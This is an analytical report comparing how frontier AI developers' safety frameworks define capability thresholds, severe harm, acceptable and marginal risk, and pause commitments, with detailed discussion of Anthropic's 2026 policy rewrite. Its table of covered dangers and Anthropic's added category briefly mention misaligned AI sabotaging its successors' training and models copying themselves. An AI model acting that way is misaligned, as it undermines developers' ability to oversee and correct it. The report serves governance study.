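# Convergence of safety definitions and thresholds across frontier AI developers

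## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and what convergence would mean

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that trains some of the most capable AI models states which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In this report, "framework" refers to all of them.

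The frameworks cover severe harm and mostly leave everyday problems to other company rules. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The risks they most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but laws in California and the European Union increasingly require something similar. The frameworks share much of their vocabulary, and the question of convergence is whether the companies mean the same thing by it.

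### From a threat model to a release decision

The steps are easiest to follow with an invented case. A developer has trained a model, Heron, and wants to sell access to it.

Before testing Heron, the developer writes down a threat model, meaning a plausible route from an AI system to a catastrophe. For example, a person with some scientific training might want to make a known pathogen but lack the practical knowledge, which a model could supply step by step. From the threat model, the developer derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the route becomes possible and stronger precautions are required. In the text that METR reproduces, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers a model that gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Those tools are the baseline, and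 uplift is what a person can do with the model beyond that baseline.

The developer then evaluates Heron. Suppose it gives forty biology students a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one. Five of the twenty students using Heron succeed, compared with two of the twenty using the baseline tools. Real evaluations combine several kinds of evidence. According to METR, Anthropic ran uplift trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with novices, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Testers must also draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, because a badly prompted model looks weaker than it would be in the hands of a determined attacker.

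Someone now has to judge whether five successes against two amount to "meaningful" assistance. The wording of the threshold does not settle this, and with groups this small, chance alone could produce the gap. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Such judgements have become harder as models improve. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out now took more subjective assessment than it would like. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" its highest level of cyber capability in an unreleased model called Astra. This is a weaker finding than showing that a model has crossed a threshold, and a developer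 has to decide whether to treat the two alike.

Outsiders may also read the same evidence differently. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Days later, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its AI research threshold because of the models it expects to build, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). This source is a newsletter with a bot as co-author, so it deserves some caution, though it quotes the filing directly. It also reports that the system card for Anthropic's newest model (the test report a developer publishes with a release), dated one day before the filing, concluded that this model alone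 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy counts a doubling of AI progress that the company either observes or expects.

The developer must put safeguards in place if it judges that Heron has crossed the threshold. These typically include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), limits on who may use the riskier functions, monitoring for misuse, and protection of the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without screening.

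The release decision comes last. Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. At the level above, Critical, it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Heron's developer may therefore sell access behind classifiers, restrict it to vetted laboratories, or keep the model in-house.

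A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold describes how much expected harm is unacceptable, measured by likelihood and severity. A model has the same abilities whether its developer sells guarded access or posts the weights for anyone to download, but the risk is very different. A company whose model crosses a capability threshold can therefore still argue that good safeguards keep the risk below its risk threshold.

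### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind had published its own by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The August 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these three companies as the only summit signatories that had released detailed policies before the summit.

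Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", but each company decides where its own thresholds lie. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers then chose their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, and that this is why they are so hard to compare.

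The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had yet to publish one: Mistral AI of France; the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI; Inflection AI; and the Technology Innovation Institute. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese.

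### Current versions

Any comparison of frameworks goes out of date quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine editions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. In the February 2026 edition, a complete rewrite, Anthropic dropped the cyber category that METR's comparison from two months earlier attributes to the company.

OpenAI's main safety framework is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match new legal requirements, and described the older document as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

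| Developer | Framework | Latest edition identified |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite in progress in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
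| xAI | Risk Management Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
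| Naver | AI Safety Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None | On METR's undated list of signatories without a framework |
| Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI | None | On METR's undated list of signatories without a framework |

The lower rows are less certain than the upper ones. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind entries may therefore name superseded editions, although Anterola and colleagues were still using version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework that month.

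### Three senses of convergence

Companies could converge on how they word a threshold, on when they judge a model to have crossed it, or on what they do afterwards. They could agree on the wording without agreeing on the other two.

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have the same sentence in their frameworks: stronger safeguards apply once a model significantly helps a novice to make a known biological weapon. Their new models are equally capable. In a trial of a harmless stand-in task, 10% of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, 27% with AI models already on the market, and 30% with either new model. Alder compares its model with the 2021 tools, finds an increase of 20 percentage points, and declares the threshold crossed. Birch compares its model with those on the market, finds an increase of 3 points, and declares the threshold not crossed. Birch is counting only marginal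 risk, the risk its model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible.

Suppose Birch then adopts Alder's baseline and accepts that its model has crossed the threshold. Alder holds its model back until outside testers have tried and failed to break the classifiers. Birch releases its model immediately, with monitoring after release, arguing that people can already buy something nearly as capable elsewhere. A reader who compared only the two documents would find no difference between the companies.

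A disagreement close to the first already exists. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's single threshold for cyberattacks describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI defines its threshold by what the model can do and Google DeepMind by how much additional harm to expect, so the same capability could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Birch's reasoning about release also has a counterpart. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model it judged to present "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

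Developers can also use different words but act similarly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their biological thresholds differently, yet during 2025 all three put stronger protections on new models because, as Bengio and colleagues recount, their own tests could not rule out misuse for biological weapons. Framework texts are therefore good evidence about wording but rather poor evidence about the other two senses of convergence, which have to be assessed from decisions on actual models.

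### Why agreement matters, and how it could do harm

The main reason to want agreement is that one developer's safeguards achieve less when a rival offers the same capability without them. An attacker refused by one developer's classifiers can turn to the rival's model. The first developer has still removed one source of help, but it bears the full burden of its safeguards for what may be a small part of the intended benefit. The problem is most serious with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that these models were less than a year behind the leading closed models. A lag that short limits how long safeguards on a closed model can keep a capability out of circulation.

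The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which, if a careful developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument has some force, but any developer can use it, including one that overstates how careless its rivals are.

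Some of Anthropic's promises now depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay until it can. Both promises require Anthropic to assess other companies' models and safeguards, and it expects that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold. If companies measured thresholds in the same way, these promises would be easier to apply and easier for outsiders to check. Anterola and colleagues point out that without such thresholds, a company can defend a fast release while claiming to meet commitments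 much like its competitors', which puts pressure on those competitors to follow.

However, developers could also converge on a definition that is wrong. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, made a model's ability to copy and sustain itself without human help a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company concluded that this ability, at the levels it had first considered, did not warrant those safeguards, and reduced it to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. Anthropic could make that correction by itself. If the whole industry had adopted the 2023 threshold as a standard, every developer would have shared the error, and correcting it would have required everyone's consent. Anthropic has also had to revise its AI research threshold twice since the rewrite of February 2026, and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". While the definitions are this unsettled,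 there is some benefit in several companies trying different ones.

A common standard could also be too low. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the April 2025 edition, expresses moderate worry about OpenAI's thresholds, especially for cyber, and a shared standard modelled on weak thresholds would spread the weakness. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calculates that even a company that adopted every leading practice now in use at any of twelve developers would score 54% on its scale, three times the median, which is therefore about 18%. If companies converged on what is typical today, they would share a standard the reviewers consider poor.

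Anterola and colleagues try to meet this objection by proposing a common floor, a minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it, which any company may exceed. A stricter developer would not have to relax anything to comply. But it would still face competitors who do only the minimum, so much depends on where the floor is set and how easily it can be raised later.

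## How the frameworks define severe harm and acceptable risk

### Which dangers the frameworks cover

Two developers can share a threshold only for a danger that both cover. The table below follows METR's December 2025 comparison and, for cyberattacks, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a Berkeley white paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026). The entries for Anthropic reflect the July 2026 edition of its policy.

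| Danger | Developers whose frameworks cover it |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | All twelve except Cohere |
| Cyberattack | All twelve except Anthropic, which dropped it in February 2026 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA; Anthropic until February 2026 |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Magic |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Naver |
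| Manipulation or persuasion | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA; OpenAI until April 2025 |
| Unlawful discrimination | Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Models that copy and sustain themselves | Magic |

Jackson and colleagues found that Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA acknowledged cyber risk but set no threshold for it. They also found that xAI relied on what it called a "basic refusal policy" and had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That leaves seven developers with a cyber threshold in their main framework: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Magic.

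Google DeepMind and OpenAI classify manipulation differently. Google DeepMind treats harmful manipulation as a severe risk with its own threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and, as Fortune reported, now handles it through its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring after release. The same revision introduced five conditions that a risk must meet to be included in the framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A harm that builds up slowly, or that nobody yet knows how to measure, will tend to fail this test however large it might become.

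Anthropic has moved its boundaries the most. In February 2026 it removed radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations, and added sabotage by misaligned AI systems, such as a model that manipulates how its successors are trained. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI note that Anthropic did not explain the removals in the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they guess that the company no longer thinks these risks are likely to end in catastrophe. The cyber change is smaller than the table suggests, because Anthropic had only ever listed cyber as a capability under assessment, without a formal threshold. Jackson and colleagues report that it also sets out risk tiers for cyber in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements. Still, Anthropic had no cyber threshold in its main policy in the same year that OpenAI was treating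 cyber as its most urgent danger.

### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI's numerical definition of severe harm is very different from the one in the two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws use the same figures, which Anterola and colleagues summarise.

| Source | People killed or seriously injured | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
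| OpenAI, 2023 trial framework | "Many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | No general figure | No general figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 thresholds | No figure ("severe scale") | No figure ("severe scale") |

If "thousands" means at least two thousand and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is at least 40 times the statutory one for casualties and 200 times for money. The monetary figure dates from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the trial version of 2023. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime worldwide costs about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By that estimate, a cyberattack would have to do as much damage as a large part of a year's cybercrime to meet OpenAI's monetary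 threshold.

Anthropic defines catastrophic risk in words, as the risk of the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. It indicates a scale for one category, saying that the novel chemical and biological weapons that concern it could have consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. Such an event would be perhaps a thousand times deadlier than OpenAI's minimum.

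Meta uses a list of outcomes it considers catastrophic, some of which are surprisingly small compared with the figures above. Examples in Jackson and colleagues' table include the fully automated break-in of a single well-protected corporate network and widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI relies on numbers more heavily than most developers, but METR describes its numbers as benchmarks for assessing models, and benchmark scores don't measure the amount of harm.

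Suppose attackers use a model to shut down a regional power grid in winter, killing 200 people and destroying $5 billion of property. The event is catastrophic under both state laws, but it falls far short of OpenAI's definition and would hardly count as the destabilisation of global systems. Meta might well include it, since this kind of automated intrusion resembles one of its listed outcomes.

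An event can also meet OpenAI's monetary figure but not California's. Suppose automated fraud costs $300 billion over several years, in millions of separate thefts. If OpenAI would add the thefts together, the total exceeds its figure. But SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues point out, and no single theft comes close to its billion-dollar figure.

These gaps affect day-to-day decisions less than their size suggests. A developer uses its definition of severe harm to choose which capabilities to watch, then bases its thresholds on what a model can do. Two developers with very different definitions could still arrive at the same threshold for biology, because a weapon that kills fifty people may require much the same help as one that kills thousands. The definitions are more likely to matter when a danger is serious enough to be covered by the law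 but too small to be covered by the company's own framework.

The definitions in the table also give no numerical probabilities, although a risk threshold needs both a probability and a level of harm. A 1% chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people has the same expected death toll as a certain attack that kills 50, but only the larger attack is severe in OpenAI's sense.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, defines systemic risk to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from developing, storing, using or deploying its most advanced models. The company's older framework sets its severity threshold so high that it excludes many events covered by the state laws. OpenAI describes the older framework as covering practices that go beyond current legal requirements, which may be true of its safeguards but not of this threshold.

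### What counts as safe enough

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels" and called its general approach "proportional". Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards". None of these phrases is defined by a number. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. Under the framework, safeguards should be "robust and effective", but someone still has to judge whether a given safeguard meets that description.

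*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* judges the frameworks against a different approach, the one safety engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. Under this approach, a company would first state the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It would then match a measured level of danger with a required level of protection, and use a risk model to show that this protection keeps the remaining risk below the limit. In an invented example, a developer might accept a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that its AI model contributes to an attack killing a thousand people. Its risk model might then show that once a quarter of novices can complete a certain laboratory task with the AI model's help, classifiers have to stop 99.9% of dangerous requests to stay within that limit. An outsider could check both measurements and dispute the calculation that connects them.

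No developer states a limit on the risk it will accept, and all twelve in that review scored below 25% on defining one. The reviewers say this omission matters because a company that states no limit still sets one through the safeguards it happens to choose, and so accepts whatever risk is left over.

Anthropic no longer tries to list in advance the safeguards that more capable models will need, an approach it found "overly rigid". It now recommends that a developer at each threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. This allows for safeguards that nobody has invented yet, and it requires the developer to reason about the danger instead of just checking that listed controls are in place. Anthropic acknowledges as a drawback that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer to address this by having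 outside bodies judge whether the arguments are adequate.

Anthropic must also explain in its periodic Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is sensible, but it makes the acceptable level of risk depend on how much good the company expects to do. On this reasoning, a developer that expects its models to cure major diseases can accept much more risk than one that expects to sell office software.

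Some parts of Anthropic's approach are measurable. The company has committed to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, which testers can check by attacking both. It also set a goal of finding ways around its own classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September. Such results measure how well a safeguard or test performs, not how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic describes the roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

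### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is all the risk a model poses after its safeguards are in place, whereas marginal risk is only the risk it adds to what already exists. A model can pose a high absolute risk but a tiny marginal one if several rivals already sell something similar.

The difficulty with judging by marginal risk is that the accepted total can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Suppose each new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each developer is willing to release any model that adds no more than that. After ten releases the chance has gone up by a full percentage point, and every developer has kept to its rule. A cap of 0.5 points on the total would have stopped the sixth release. (The numbers are invented, and real risks would not add up so neatly.)

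A single careless release can have a similar effect. Once one company sells a dangerous capability without safeguards, a second company that does the same adds little risk, because attackers can already get the capability elsewhere. If the second company drops its safeguards, a third has even less reason to keep its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could let standards weaken collectively.

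The developers justify judging risk this way by citing a collective action problem, in which a company that holds back alone loses ground and prevents little harm. This reasoning is hard to fault for any single decision, but each developer treats the others' conduct as fixed when it is partly a response to its own. For example, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but whether those risks are unavoidable depends partly on what rivals would do if Anthropic held back.

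Anthropic has set some limits on its use of the marginal-risk argument. If it concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how this affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Where marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own marginal contribution is small. These rules would make upward drift in risk visible but would not stop it, since a company can disclose the rising risk and proceed.

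The baseline used in a threshold is separate from the comparison a company makes when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI measures novices' uplift in biology against the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a competitor releases a better model. Amazon's cyber threshold is based on uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, so a rival's release can make the threshold harder to reach. A company with a fixed baseline will still notice that its model is dangerous, but it may then decide to release the model anyway because it adds little to the existing risk.

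### When a developer has to stop

METR also recorded which frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment (making a model available) and development (continuing to train it) when safeguards are inadequate. Arranged by company, its findings from December 2025 look like this:

| Conditions for halting | Developers |
|---|---|
| Both deployment and development | Anthropic (until February 2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 |
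| Deployment only | Amazon, xAI, Naver |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

The difference between the two matters most for dangers that arise inside the company. A model that helps novices make weapons does little harm unless it is deployed or stolen. A model that speeds up AI research or sabotages its successors could do damage before any customer uses it, and a promise to halt deployment would not prevent that damage.

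Under one of the plainer rules, Meta "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. But Meta defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. If that word excludes anything a rival's model could also do, the threshold depends on competitors' models too. Before April 2025, OpenAI would release nothing above "medium risk", according to Fortune. It replaced that simpler limit with a rule that blocks deployment at High and also applies to development at Critical.

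It is difficult to predict from these clauses whether a company would stop. The reviewers found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or could veto it. A tick in METR's comparison therefore shows that a condition exists but gives little indication of how binding it is.

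The frameworks of all three leading companies address competitors' conduct. Google DeepMind observes that its framework will reduce risk for society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Taken alone, this sentence describes a limit on what one company can achieve. It does not permit relaxing safeguards, though it would be a convenient reason for doing so. OpenAI goes further. It takes account of other actors through what it calls "marginal risk" and, according to Fortune, might even release a critical-risk model if a rival did so first. These terms could change again, because OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

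At Anthropic, competitor clauses have existed since the first policy, but their role has changed a great deal.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, tied increasing capability to a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. By May 2025, the company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

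Anthropic's commitment always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the earlier editions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, broadened the exception considerably. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. It would then make the case to the US government for regulation. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it.

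Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse as unconditional commitments. More demanding measures, including security strong enough to prevent states from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave several reasons besides the collective action problem. It had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the risk would be clear enough for other companies and governments to act. Instead it encountered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.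 Anthropic had taken precautions in these cases, but could not persuade others with such uncertain evidence.

Anthropic also concluded that it could not meet some of its future requirements alone. For example, it cited the research organisation RAND, which had described its highest standard of model security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Government action had been slow, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

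Williams and Freund argue that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so means expensive safeguards or even a halt. Removing these consequences might therefore produce more honest assessments, but a declaration without them gives less protection.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. This is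 one person's recollection, but it explains why some critics regard the rewrite as a broken promise.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected above all that nothing in the new policy blocks a release: "You can just release things." In a companion post, he wrote that Anthropic was basically replacing hard commitments with arguments that it found reasonable itself. Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They thought a pause would have sent a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act, and that a report finding the risk unacceptable but justifying deployment anyway would not have the same effect. They worried that companies which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would weaken their own commitments without adopting its new reporting. They also argued that if collective action was really the problem, Anthropic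 should be pushing harder for regulation.

They came to a more favourable view. They thought Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They had never thought a pause likely, and using the exception would have given the company a motive to understate its marginal risk, so they considered dropping the commitment openly the most honest option. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, but noted that the company still largely assesses its own work.

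Anthropic's old commitment was also conditional, but the starting point has changed. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic began from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. As a result, the policy no longer favours caution when the evidence about competitors is poor, which Anthropic expects to be common.

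The new promises to delay also leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic has a model past its AI research threshold, and one rival has a similar model with poor safeguards. Anthropic then has no obligation to delay, because it is not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic gave this same situation as its reason for the rewrite. It also promises to make a significant effort to match better safeguards that a competitor already uses, if it could do so at similar cost, but it will not necessarily hold back a model in the meantime.

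None of the four revisions up to July 2026 restored the old commitment. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the current text adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises do not cover. Later in April, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The July revision narrowed one internal check by requiring that at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, receive the fully unredacted reports.

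Anthropic may yet add a different kind of limit. In a roadmap dated 19 October 2026, it planned a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). At the end of November it voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that chief executive Dario Amodei called the training delay a proactive step, not a response to a security or safety risk. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how the company would apply the promises in its policy.

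## Biological, cyber and AI research thresholds compared

A capability threshold usually has four parts: who the model might help, what they could then do, the baseline for measuring that help, and a test for whether the model has crossed the threshold. The test is based on either what the model can do or how much harm its use would probably cause. Two companies can agree on three of these parts and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

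The companies' current texts date from different times. Anthropic last revised its thresholds in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, replaced the September 2025 edition on 17 April, but the wording of its main thresholds for biology and cyberattacks did not change. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, and its *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying them on 1 September 2026. For Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, the latest wording identified is from 2025, and METR reproduced much of it that December. Any of these four may have changed its text since.

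### Biological weapons: the lower thresholds

Several of these thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and some cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer and threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Baseline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (2026; replaced CBRN-3) | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None stated | Capability |
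| Anthropic, novel weapons (2026; replaced CBRN-4) | "a well-resourced team" | Design and deploy a novel weapon, "end-to-end" | Best AI models of 2023 | Capability |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | "novice" actors | "create known biological or chemical threats" | Tools of 2021 | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | An expert, or nobody | Develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or automate the whole process | None stated | Capability |
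| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 (2026; wording unchanged) | "low to medium resourced actors" | Carry out "reference scenarios" | No generative AI | Expected harm |
| Microsoft, High (2025) | A "medium-skilled actor", or an expert | A known threat for the former, a novel one for the expert | None in the threshold | Capability |
| Microsoft, Critical (2025) | A "low-skilled actor", or an expert | A known threat for the former, a "highly dangerous novel threat" for the expert | None in the threshold | Capability |
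| Amazon (2025) | "malicious actors" | Develop weapons | Other public research and tools | Capability |
| Meta (2025) | "low and moderate skill actors", up to expert groups | Known weapons, up to novel ones | What the model would "uniquely enable" | Capability, tied to listed outcomes |
| xAI (2025) | Not part of the threshold | Not part of the threshold | None | Benchmark results |

The lower thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft describe almost the same kind of person. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, Microsoft's is someone with a STEM education, and OpenAI's novice has "a basic relevant technical background". All three thresholds concern known weapons, so a model that could reliably guide a biology graduate through making and releasing a known pathogen would cross all of them.

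The companies name their levels differently, so the labels are a poor guide for comparing them. OpenAI's "novice" is roughly Microsoft's "medium-skilled actor", and OpenAI's text has no equivalent of Microsoft's low-skilled actor. The less a person knows, the more the model has to supply, so a threshold that names a less skilled person is harder to reach. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, names an individual with "only introductory biology experience". Magic, which builds coding models, names a non-expert but also requires the weapon to be a viable pandemic agent, which makes its threshold harder to reach.

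The thresholds also differ slightly in what the person has to achieve. OpenAI's covers creating a threat, whereas Anthropic's and Microsoft's also cover deploying or delivering it. If the thresholds are read literally, a model that could help a graduate produce a dangerous agent but not spread it would cross only OpenAI's. Anthropic also requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so help with a poison that could kill a dozen people would not count. OpenAI's threshold has no such condition, though its framework as a whole is about severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or injuries.

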